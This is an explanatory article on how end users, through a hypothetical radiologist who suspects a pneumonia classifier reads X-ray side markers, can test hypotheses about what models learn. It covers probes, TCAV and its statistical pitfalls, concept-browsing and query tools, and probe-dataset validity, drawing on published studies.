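# How end users can test their own hypotheses about what a model has learned

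## What a user's hypothesis about a model claims

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build one that detects pneumonia, developers collect thousands of chest X-rays with known diagnoses and run a training procedure, which adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with those diagnoses. The result is a classifier, which takes an X-ray and returns a score, such as 0.91 for pneumonia. No one specifies what in the picture should count, so people who work with the classifier may suspect that it has learned something odd, and its developers may be unable to tell them offhand whether they are right.

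Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute the score in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones for the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations* for the given input. There are thousands of them, and none is labeled with a term such as "rib" or "fluid". People, however, describe X-rays using *concepts*, which are properties that a person can name or show by examples, such as "striped" for a photograph or "has a side marker" for an X-ray.

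Training favours whatever predicts the diagnosis in the training data, whether or not there is a medical reason for it. A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts the right answer in that data but has no proper connection with it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found that the hospital an X-ray comes from can be such a cue. In the study's data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Ranking the X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cue was also easy to detect, since a network trained to identify the hospital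 was right for more than 99.9% of the images from either place. The study's pneumonia network, trained on both hospitals together, had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system.

### The radiologist's suspicion

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist uses a pneumonia classifier that its vendor trained partly on her own hospital's archive. Technicians place a small lead letter, L or R, beside the patient to distinguish left from right on the X-ray. This marker appears in an upper corner of images from the emergency department, but the outpatient clinic's software crops it out. Emergency patients have pneumonia more often. After some weeks, the radiologist notices that the classifier gives high scores to lungs that look clear to her, and that the marker is nearly always visible in these images. She tells a colleague that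 "the AI is reading the marker".

She is an *end user*, someone who uses or is affected by a model and has no training in building or analysing one. Her patients are end users too. In *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguish end users, who may not know how a model works, from the "architects" and "trainers" who develop models or apply them to new tasks.

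Her remark to the colleague can mean three different things.

It may be a *behavioural hypothesis*, a claim about how the model's outputs change with its inputs, such as that the pneumonia score will fall if she erases the marker from an X-ray and changes nothing else. She can test this using only X-rays, an image editor and the model's scores, but she needs to compare the result with other edits, because any edit might change the score a little. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran almost exactly this test on networks they had trained to detect COVID-19. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping the markers affected the predictions significantly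 more than swapping random patches of the same size.

Or she may mean an *encoding hypothesis*, the claim that information about a concept can be read from the model's internal state. The usual tool for testing this is a probe, a small separate classifier. An analyst runs X-rays with and without the marker through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart from those activations alone. If the probe also succeeds on X-rays it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the marker. This test requires access to the activations, which commercial products seldom expose.

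The *use hypothesis* is that the model's output depends on the concept it encodes, which is what most people would take her to mean. Neither an edited picture nor a probe is quite enough to test this. The test requires changing the information about the marker inside the network, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the score changes.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose the radiologist paints a black square over the marker and the score drops from 0.91 to 0.70. The drop may not support the behavioural hypothesis, because the square is a new object in the picture and a square over the shoulder might have had the same effect. Or the network may respond to any bright object near the edge, such as the marker or the wire of a heart monitor. In that case, erasing the marker does lower the score, but the activations hold no separate record of markers, and a probe that has to tell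 markers from wires will fail.

If the score stays the same without the marker, the network may still use the marker when it is present. If pictures from the emergency department also have a typical grain because a portable machine took them, that grain can be enough to keep the score up. A second clue like this is plausible, since many regions of the picture contributed to the answer in Zech and colleagues' network that identified hospitals. She may also miss a change in the score if the product displays only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", because a fall from 0.91 to 0.70 may leave the displayed result unchanged.

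A network can also carry a trace of the marker through its layers without any effect on the score. *Encoding* is then true and the other two claims are false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks internally, describes such information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing. The only impossible combination is use without encoding, but it can seem to occur when a probe looks at the wrong layer or only for simple patterns.

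A probe can detect a property that is of no use for the task a model was trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the networks, they kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from these networks' sentence representations with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a twin trained on sentences of mixed tense. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word representations, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the team started from random word representations instead, probe accuracy fell to about 60%, which is still above guessing.

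The question matters more in medical imaging because networks can predict a patient's sex or race from a chest X-ray. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, wrote that it remained unclear how to establish whether a model actually uses such information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to find out using 230,697 images from a Boston hospital. They took the final activations of six networks and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a given patient characteristic. They then retrained simple classifiers for ten findings, including pneumonia, on what was left and measured how much performance fell. Probes predicted sex from the activations with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered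 performance by less than 0.001. Removing heart failure, which probes predicted with an AUC of only 0.774, lowered performance by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 characteristics.

These figures make it hard to treat a probe's strength as a measure of how much a network uses what the probe detects. They don't establish what the networks rely on, and Kim and colleagues state that their measure is associational, because removing "heart failure" also removes whatever in the image goes along with it. The removal was also incomplete, since a more flexible probe could still read sex from the cleaned activations with an AUC of 0.97.

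Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give a general rule for showing that a network uses some information: selectively remove or change that information and check whether later computation changes as expected. To test the radiologist's hypothesis, an engineer would alter the activations to resemble those of an unmarked X-ray and compare the effect on the score with that of a random alteration of equal size. A null result would not rule out the hypothesis because, as Hu and colleagues note, later parts of a network can partly compensate for a part that an experimenter has disabled.

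### Why the user should be the one to ask

A developer could run all of these tests better than the radiologist, who sees only the model's score and has perhaps an hour to spend on them. The developer has the activations, the training data, thousands of labelled images and probably some training in experimental design.

The developer often doesn't suspect that the model is using the marker. To suspect it, someone has to know that the marker has no bearing on pneumonia, that it appears in one department's images but not another's, and that the images of clear lungs with high scores keep coming from the same place. These cases don't show up in an overall accuracy figure. Testing on images from the same sources as the training data won't reveal them either, because the cue works there. The COVID-19 networks of DeGrave and colleagues did well on such images but lost half of their predictive performance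 on images from other hospitals. Even images from elsewhere can share a cue with the training data, so a good result at a new hospital doesn't prove that the model's score is based on the lungs.

The argument for end users as testers predates the current interest in what networks encode. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, started with programs that sort a person's e-mail or decide which messages may interrupt her. In software testing, an oracle is a person or mechanism that can determine whether an output is correct, and for such programs the only oracle is the user. By professional standards she is a poor tester, with no training and no large set of labelled cases. Studies of spreadsheet users also suggested that she would judge perhaps fewer than ten cases before losing patience. The practical problem was therefore choosing which few cases to show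 her.

The team recruited 48 people, none of them computer science majors, and gave each of them four versions of a program that filed newsgroup messages under cars, motorcycles, computers or religion. The classifier was 85% accurate, which left 30 mistakes in each set of 200 messages, and participants had ten minutes per version to find them. With no guidance, they found 6.5 mistakes on average. When the program pointed them to the messages the classifier was least confident about, they found 12.2. With two other ways of choosing messages, they found 10.3 and 10.0.

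Using the classifier's confidence to choose test cases can miss mistakes that the classifier makes confidently. For example, the classifier put a short message asking about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship under computers when it belonged under religion. In the confidence version, 9 of the 24 participants who saw the message caught the mistake, compared with 19 of 23 in a version that favoured messages with few informative words. In separate simulations without human participants, picking the most typical examples of each category usually found no more mistakes than picking at random, because even a poor classifier gets typical examples right.

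Nearly all the participants were students working on messages from 1994 in which they had no personal stake, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to a clinic. The participants, who served as the oracle, also made mistakes. When they firmly marked a label as wrong, they were right 77% of the time, judging by the newsgroup the message came from. Groce and colleagues measured success at finding failures. A list of misfiled messages can give a user a hypothesis about what is going wrong, but it does not test that hypothesis.

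In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a method for people with little or no knowledge of machine learning to define a concept by supplying examples of it, and then test how sensitive a network's answers are to that concept. The question was now what a model's answers depend on, rather than where it fails. In 2019, Gehrmann and colleagues listed a range of interactive tools, some meant for end users, for testing hypotheses about the patterns a model may have learned.

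The radiologist can test her hypothesis and still get a wrong answer, and no interface prevents this by itself. Suppose she collects fifty X-rays with the marker and fifty without. The first fifty all come from the emergency department, where patients lie down in front of a portable machine, and the others come from the clinic, where patients stand. A difference between the two sets may then reflect posture or the machine rather than the marker. Scores also vary from picture to picture for many reasons, so if she tests the marker, the name stamp, the border and the collarbones on a handful of films each, one of them may well seem to matter by chance. And because she already believes the marker matters, she is likely to pick films on which it ought to show an effect and to accept a fall in the score from 0.91 to 0.88 as proof, a tendency that psychologists call confirmation bias.

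## Asking about a concept by giving examples of it

People who can't define a concept precisely can often point to examples of it. Kim and colleagues built their 2017 method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), on that ability. To ask about the marker, the radiologist supplies X-rays that show it, such as the fifty she has already collected. Fewer may be enough, since one of the team's experiments used thirty pictures per concept, found with an image search engine. The concept doesn't have to be one of the model's output classes, and nobody has to retrain the model. However, an engineer at the vendor would have to run the computation for her, because it uses the model's activations.

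### From examples to a score

The engineer adds a second set of X-rays, drawn at random from the archive, and runs both sets through the network. At one chosen layer, each X-ray produces a list of activations, which the engineer treats as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The engineer then trains a linear classifier to separate the marker points from the random points as well as possible with a flat boundary, such as a line when there are two activations or a plane when there are three.

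The *concept activation vector* (CAV) is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the side with the marker examples. It is the classifier's estimate of how the activations change as an X-ray becomes more like the marker examples and less like the random ones.

This classifier is a probe, so measuring its accuracy on new X-rays tests the hypothesis that the model encodes the concept. The result depends on the layer. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, classifiers could pick out colours at every layer but recognised objects and people better in later layers.

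The next step concerns use. For one pneumonia X-ray, the engineer computes the *gradient* of the pneumonia score, a list of how fast the score would rise if each activation rose slightly on its own. (The score here is the raw number that the network's last step converts into a figure such as 0.91.) Write *f(x)* for the activations of X-ray *x*, *h* for the rest of the network up to the raw score, and *v* for the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

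S(x) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = gradient · CAV

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Suppose the layer has only two activations, the gradient is (0.4, −0.2) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 0.4 × 0.6 + (−0.2) × 0.8 = 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08. Moving the activations a distance of 0.01 along the CAV would raise the raw score by about 0.0008.

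S describes a single image. The *TCAV score* is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 82 of 100 pneumonia X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.82. A score near 1 means a small step towards the concept nearly always raises the class score, and a score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect.

A TCAV score of 0.82 means that S was positive for 82 of the 100 images. It does not mean that the marker accounts for 82% of the pneumonia score, or that erasing it would change the result for 82 patients. The TCAV score ignores the size of S, so an image with S = 0.08 counts the same as one with S = 0.00001. If S were 0.001 for the 82 images and −0.5 for the other 18, the TCAV score would still be 0.82, although the average sensitivity would be about −0.09. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that takes the size of S into account.

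S also describes only the effect of a tiny step from an image's current position. It doesn't show what happens when the marker disappears altogether, and the engineer can compute it even for an X-ray without a marker. A score near 0 usually means that steps towards the concept lower the class score. But as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*, the formula counts a sensitivity of exactly zero as negative, so a network that ignored the concept completely would also get 0.

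TCAV comes closer to testing the use hypothesis than the other two claims in the radiologist's remark, because S measures how a change inside the network affects the output. The change is calculated, in one direction and of minimal size. Whether that direction represents the marker or something else in the fifty X-rays is a separate problem.

### Ruling out chance

A linear classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even random ones, so TCAV always produces a CAV and a score. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random examples. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score is further from 0.5 than variation between runs would be likely to produce by chance. If it is, they accept that the concept is related to the class.

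"Rare" usually means a probability below 0.05. Kim and colleagues tighten this limit with a Bonferroni correction, which divides it by the number of tests. They divide by two, which would give 0.025. This does little to protect a user who tries many concepts from false positives. Ten concepts at nine layers make 90 tests, and at a limit of 0.025 about two would pass by chance even if none of the concepts mattered.

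The test removed some false results in the team's own experiments. At one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the CAVs at that layer failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

However, only the random examples change between retrainings. The network, the pneumonia images and the fifty marker images stay the same, so the 500 scores are not independent evidence about the marker.

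Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed how much the choice of random examples affects the results. They kept the concept examples fixed and drew new random examples for each run, using models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The variance of the CAV was roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples gave about a tenth of the variance. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same however many random examples went into each CAV. They warn that a practitioner may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

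Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images, whose S is close to zero. A very small shift in the CAV can change the sign of S for many of these images at once, which makes the score jump. Averaging over separate runs helps because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For a stable score, they therefore recommend several runs with a modest number of random examples in each, rather than one run with all of them.

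That calculation assumes the runs are independent, which is true only if one takes the fifty marker images as given. Suppose the radiologist picked fifty X-rays at random and called them a concept. Their average activations would differ slightly from the archive's by chance. Every retraining would use the same fifty X-rays, so every CAV would reflect the same chance difference. With large random sets, the CAVs would be nearly identical, and the 500 scores would cluster tightly around some value that need not be 0.5. The t-test could then give a significant result for a concept that doesn't exist.

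More retraining also makes it easier to pass the test. Say the scores average 0.52 and typically differ from that average by 0.1. With 20 runs, the average is 0.9 standard errors from 0.5, which is unremarkable. If the engineer uses the same marker images and pneumonia cases but does 500 runs, the average is 4.5 standard errors from 0.5, which would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

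The test does rule out a score that depended on a lucky batch of random pictures. To find out whether the score depends on her choice of marker images, the radiologist would have to collect another fifty, preferably from other weeks and machines, and have the engineer repeat the analysis. The engineer could also run the procedure on many sets of fifty random X-rays, treating each set as if it were a concept. If such sets often scored 0.8, the marker's 0.82 would mean very little.

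Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept examples as a random sample too. In their version of repeated runs, each run gets its own share of both kinds of examples. That makes the runs independent, but five runs would leave the radiologist with only ten marker images for each CAV. The CAVs become noisier, which also pulls the average score towards 0.5. They therefore advise using all the examples for one CAV and no longer counting each image as yes or no.

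In their version, the engineer first estimates how much S would vary for each image if the CAV came from a different sample of examples. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.04. An image with S = 0.08 is two standard deviations above zero and adds 0.98 to the count. An image with S = 0.004 adds 0.54, because its true sensitivity is almost as likely to be negative as positive. In ordinary TCAV, each would add 1. These numbers are the probabilities that the true sensitivity is positive, if the estimation errors follow a normal distribution and all values of the true sensitivity are assumed equally likely beforehand.

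Schnoor and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, using ten visual attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn samples per setting. The ordinary score varied most from sample to sample, while the smoothed versions ranked the concepts in nearly the same order. This is consistent with the finding that averaging stabilises the ordinary score, so someone whose software offers only that score still has reason to average over several runs.

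In the bird experiment, some attributes were more common in certain species, so a CAV could partly reflect the species instead of the attribute. Smoothing cannot remove this problem. With more photographs, the estimate became steadier, but it still differed from a CAV that gave each species equal weight.

The usual margin of error for "82 of 100", about 8 percentage points either way, is similarly incomplete because it covers only the choice of the 100 pneumonia images. All 100 sensitivities are computed from the same CAV, so an error in the CAV can shift many of them in the same direction.

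### Comparing one concept with another

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair, which differ from random pictures in mostly the same ways. For such cases they propose a *relative CAV*, made by replacing the random examples with examples of the other concept. With three or more concepts, the analyst can compare one with all the others combined, such as stripes with dots and meshes.

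The radiologist could use this to separate the marker from the wires of a heart monitor. The engineer would train the classifier to distinguish X-rays with markers from X-rays with wires. A high TCAV score would then mean that moving from "wire" towards "marker" tends to raise the pneumonia score.

A relative score can't replace the comparison with random X-rays. It could be high because markers raise the pneumonia score or because wires lower it. It could also be close to 0.5 if both raise the pneumonia score about equally. Swapping the two concepts reverses the arrow, so 0.82 for marker against wire becomes 0.18 for wire against marker, unless some sensitivities are exactly zero.

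Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs for many of their tests on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image networks of the mid-2010s. Some results were expected, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines. Others pointed to biases in the training data, such as the relevance of "female" to the class "apron". Both networks are now mainly of historical interest, but the method isn't limited to them. Wenkmann and Garreau also computed CAVs in a small language model and in models that combine images with text.

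A user can also check a CAV without statistics by having the software sort pictures by how closely their activations line up with it, then looking at the top of the list. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO" in the same experiments, the first three showed pinstripes, which may relate to suits or ties. If the radiologist sorted a few hundred X-rays by her marker CAV and found images from the portable machine at the top, with or without a marker, she would know something was wrong with her examples.

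### Captioned pictures and retinal photographs

Checking whether TCAV scores are right requires a network whose cues are already known. Kim and colleagues made a dataset of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written into each picture. They trained four networks, each on a version of the dataset with a different amount of noise in the captions. With no noise, a picture of a cab always carried the word "cab". With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one. A network could learn to rely on the object, the caption or both.

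The team then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, that meant the network could classify the picture from the object alone. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, reliance on the image varied between the networks. Both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept rose with the amount of noise.

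This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from four networks and mostly two classes, and accuracy without captions only approximates what a network uses when the caption is there. The concept was also unusually clean, because the researchers made their caption examples by shuffling all the other pixels in the picture, so nothing but the caption could set those examples apart. The radiologist can't do that with X-rays from a working archive.

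The paper's study with people tested a different kind of explanation, the *saliency map*, which shades each pixel of a picture by how strongly the class score responds to it. Kim and colleagues recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them saliency maps from two of the networks, the one with no caption noise and the one with 100% noise. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two types of map. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the model.

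Workers using the maps identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of map pointed to the correct answer, the other type didn't.

The result gives the radiologist reason to be careful with saliency maps, which their software might well offer. It is weaker evidence for TCAV, because the workers never saw a TCAV score. The study compared the scores themselves with people's readings of saliency maps, so it doesn't show whether the same workers would have drawn better conclusions from a TCAV chart.

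Their medical example is closer to the radiologist's situation. The model grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that threatens sight, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors base the grade on signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. The team used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with one medical expert.

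At grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At grade 1, the model departed from medical practice, with a relatively high score for a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade. This fitted a known fault of the model, which often graded mild cases as 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1.

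The doctor knew that this sign belongs to a different grade, which the score didn't indicate. The model's tendency to overgrade is consistent with the TCAV result but doesn't confirm it, since other features of the photographs could cause the same errors. An expert interpreted the results, but the researchers ran the analysis. The paper doesn't show a doctor forming and testing her own hypothesis.

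### Browsing concepts that an algorithm has found

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface for people without expertise in deep learning. Users don't have to write code or supply examples of concepts. An existing algorithm called ACE finds the concepts by cutting 50 pictures of a class into pieces, at three levels of detail, and grouping pieces with similar activations. Each group becomes a candidate concept, with ten per class by default. The software then trains 20 CAVs for each candidate, averages the TCAV scores and uses a t-test to discard candidates whose scores are too close to 0.5.

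This produced 1,211 concepts for 143 of the 1,000 classes that GoogLeNet can recognise. The concepts are too many to read as a list, so ConceptExplainer groups similar ones from different classes and displays them on a map. Users can then see which concepts raise or lower the score for "zebra", which ones "police van" and "ambulance" have in common, and which ones influenced the result for a particular picture. The concepts have no names, so users have to look at a handful of picture fragments for each one and work out what they share.

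The design suits someone who has no hypothesis yet. The radiologist already has one, but she could examine it only if the algorithm happened to isolate the marker. A small letter in the corner of an X-ray might easily end up in a larger piece of background. If no marker concept appeared on the map, she couldn't tell whether the network didn't use markers or ACE had missed them.

Huang and colleagues tested the interface with nine graduate students in computer science and one data analyst. None had expertise in deep learning or had heard of concept-based explanations, but they were not typical end users. After a training session, the participants examined the concepts of single classes, compared two similar classes and looked for what seven kinds of vehicle had in common. They then explored freely for at least ten minutes. Sessions averaged 86 minutes.

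The participants generally rated the interface as easy to learn and use. In the free exploration, nine of the ten chose their own goals and one asked for a suggestion. While looking at individual pictures, a couple of them noticed without prompting that some tigers in the dataset were labeled "tiger cat". Anyone could confirm this by looking at the pictures.

Their conclusions about the network are harder to judge. Participants sometimes got stuck on concepts whose fragments had no visible theme. Four had trouble matching concepts to the parts of a picture, and three found some results counterintuitive. One asked why the network had classified cabs correctly when all the concepts had a negative influence on them. The cab score may still have been the highest of any class, since a negative S means only that a small step towards the concept would lower the score. The interface had no way to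 show this.

Huang and colleagues collected ratings and comments but didn't score the participants' conclusions against a known answer, and they had no comparison group that worked with ordinary example pictures. The study therefore shows that people with a technical education can use the interface to form ideas about a model, but not how many of those ideas were correct.

### Querying concepts in words

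Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) took a different approach in *What do You Mean?*. Users of their system, SECA, type a query in ordinary words, such as "orange-stripe AND light AND NOT chassis", and get a measure of how strongly that combination is associated with the model's answers. Balayn and colleagues intended SECA for developers and auditors, but the queries require no knowledge of neural networks.

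People have to annotate pictures before anyone can ask a question. SECA first produces saliency maps for a few hundred pictures. Annotators, who can be paid crowd workers, draw boxes around the highlighted areas and describe what they see there, for instance "hair" with the attributes "black" and "short". The software merges synonyms and builds a table with one row per picture. The columns record whether an annotator named each concept in a highlighted area, and which class the model predicted.

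SECA then answers a query by running a statistical test on this table. Suppose the radiologist's hospital had 300 annotated X-rays, and the classifier had labeled half of them pneumonia. Annotators had named the marker in the highlighted areas of 90 pneumonia predictions and 30 of the others. SECA applies a chi-square test, which measures how far these counts are from those expected if the marker and the prediction were unrelated. The result here is 50, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. SECA also reports Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one and is 0.41 in this example.

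The main advantage over TCAV is being able to combine concepts in a query, since TCAV would need a set of example pictures for every combination. The radiologist could ask about "marker AND NOT wire" without collecting new X-rays, as long as the annotators had named both.

Balayn and colleagues tested SECA on models with planted cues. For a task that classified pedestrians as male or female, they added text to street photographs that differed between the classes. SECA found all of these text cues. In one version, pictures of women had white dates and pictures of men had yellow ones. SECA's highest-ranked concepts were yellow text, with a Cramér's V of up to 0.96, and white text, at 0.83 for the colour alone. In another version, only the combination of colour and type of text distinguished the classes, and combinations such as "yellow-hour" ranked highest, with values of about 0.6.

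It also returned a few concepts that probably didn't matter. "Coat" was significant in one test, with a value of 0.19, apparently because coats appeared next to the added text and the saliency maps highlighted both. All such false results had values below 0.2, so the researchers reported only concepts above that level. The cutoff also reduces chance findings. The pedestrian task had 78 named elements, so about four would be significant at the 0.05 level even if none were related to the predictions. A value of 0.2 is a much stricter standard, equivalent to a chi-square of 12 with 300 pictures and two classes.

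Balayn and colleagues also compared SECA with ACE, the algorithm behind ConceptExplainer. ACE mostly picked out colours, and it was often unclear whether a group of grey fragments stood for water, a shark's fin or its stomach. SECA's concepts were easier to interpret because a person had already named them.

In these tests, the researchers did the naming themselves. They annotated 300 pictures for each task, agreed on how detailed the descriptions should be, and knew which cues they had planted. The results show that the statistics can recover a cue when careful annotators describe the pictures, but no end user tested a suspicion of their own.

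SECA also depends on saliency maps, including SmoothGrad, one of the two types used in the Mechanical Turk study. Its annotators have an easier task, since they only name what is highlighted and the software looks for patterns across hundreds of pictures. But if a map highlights the coat beside the text, the coat will be recorded in the table. A Cramér's V of 0.41 for the radiologist's marker would likewise be only an association. If the maps often highlighted the upper corner of emergency X-rays because of the X-rays' grain, annotators would write down "marker" there, and the query would return the same figure.

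## When the measured concept is not the one the user meant

Suppose the vendor's archive pools X-rays from ten hospitals, and the radiologist's fifty marker images all come from her own. The engineer draws fifty random X-rays from the archive, and five of them also come from the radiologist's hospital. A linear classifier that ignored the marker and recognised only the hospital would correctly classify all fifty marker images and 45 of the random ones. The engineer would then report a CAV for "marker" with 95% accuracy, although it points towards the hospital.

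This could easily happen, since Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital almost perfectly. If pneumonia is also more common at the radiologist's hospital, the pneumonia classifier may have learned to raise its score for images from there, in which case the TCAV score for "marker" would be high. The result would probably also pass the significance test, because every retraining uses the same fifty images.

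Psychologists call this a problem of *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. For example, an arithmetic test of long word problems may partly measure reading. More data of the same kind doesn't help. If the radiologist used five hundred marker images from the same hospital, she would measure the same unintended concept more precisely.

### Different pictures, different explanations

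A *probe dataset* is the set of examples that define a concept or that people have labelled with concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined how much an explanation depends on this dataset. They used two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and Pascal (10,103), to explain a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

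The simplest method finds the labelled concepts that best predict the network's answers. For "hockey arena", the top concepts included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. A second method names single units of the network after the concept they respond to most. Between the two datasets, the names differed greatly for 60 of 123 units, including one that was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

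For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues made CAVs for 32 concepts from both Pascal and ADE20k and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, even though the classifiers behind the CAVs worked well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. This is possible because a layer has so many activations that boundaries at very different angles can separate the same two groups. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the CAVs differ because the datasets' contents do. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Some of the difference may also be noise, which one could estimate by comparing CAVs from two halves of the same dataset.

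They advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. The radiologist can't do this alone, but the vendor could supply the images. However, a faithful sample also reproduces coincidences in the training data, so if markers and hospitals are correlated in the archive, they will be correlated in the sample. She needs images that are otherwise typical of the archive but include both marked and unmarked X-rays from the same hospital.

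The comparison images matter as much as the examples. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and made CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for. With random comparison images, the classifiers identified these signs with only 50–65% accuracy. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings often resembled each other most. For example, the only concept with any similarity to "regular vascular structures" was "irregular vascular structures", probably because the two shared their comparison images. Both CAVs may have captured little more than whether blood vessels were visible.

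Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores, even though the TCAV scores for these signs looked sensible. Irregular signs raised the melanoma score, as a doctor would expect, and many results agreed across layers, so a dermatologist who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt them.

Someone can also change the result on purpose by altering the concept images. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so that the images' activations moved towards those of other pictures. TCAV then no longer rated stripes as important for zebras, and it rated corgis as important for honeycombs. Repeating the analysis with 70 sets of random images didn't expose the manipulation, because every run used the altered examples. Changes computed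 for one network also worked on others with a different design. Nobody is likely to tamper with the radiologist's X-rays, and accidental differences such as image compression would rarely have so strong an effect. But the experiment shows that pictures with obvious stripes can produce a CAV that has little to do with stripes, so users can't establish what a CAV means just by looking through the examples.

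### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues wrote a program called Elements to study concepts that tend to appear together. It generates pictures of simple shapes with different colours, textures, sizes and positions. The researchers set the rules for each class, so they know which concepts a network needs to classify the pictures accurately. In one version of the dataset, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In a second, only triangles could be red. In a third, red and triangle always occurred together.

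Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on each version and compared the CAVs. Those for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first network, were slightly similar in the second and almost identical in the third. They call this *entanglement*. They then tested the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores at several layers. In the second, "red" also scored high, although colour has nothing to do with the class.

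The researchers think the second network probably didn't use red, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This is indirect evidence, since a network could give red triangles a slightly higher score and still classify every picture correctly. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin-cancer network on images that never contained the outline of a microscope lens, an artefact, then added it to test images, making it more and more common among the melanomas. The network can't have learned to rely on something absent from its training images, so the outline's importance should have been zero throughout. Instead, the score from a linear probe rose as the outline became more correlated with melanoma, up to 12% of the total importance of 18 concepts and classes, and two CAV-based scores stayed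 high.

The diagnosis can bias the radiologist's test in the same way. Suppose forty of her fifty marked X-rays show pneumonia, but only five of the random ones do. The CAV may then point partly towards pneumonia, and moving towards pneumonia raises the pneumonia score.

Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. When the network had not learned the lens, ICON's estimate for it stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The estimate rose to 43% in networks trained with the lens in up to 90% of melanoma images. ICON also reports how much of the variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder may mean that the list is missing something important.

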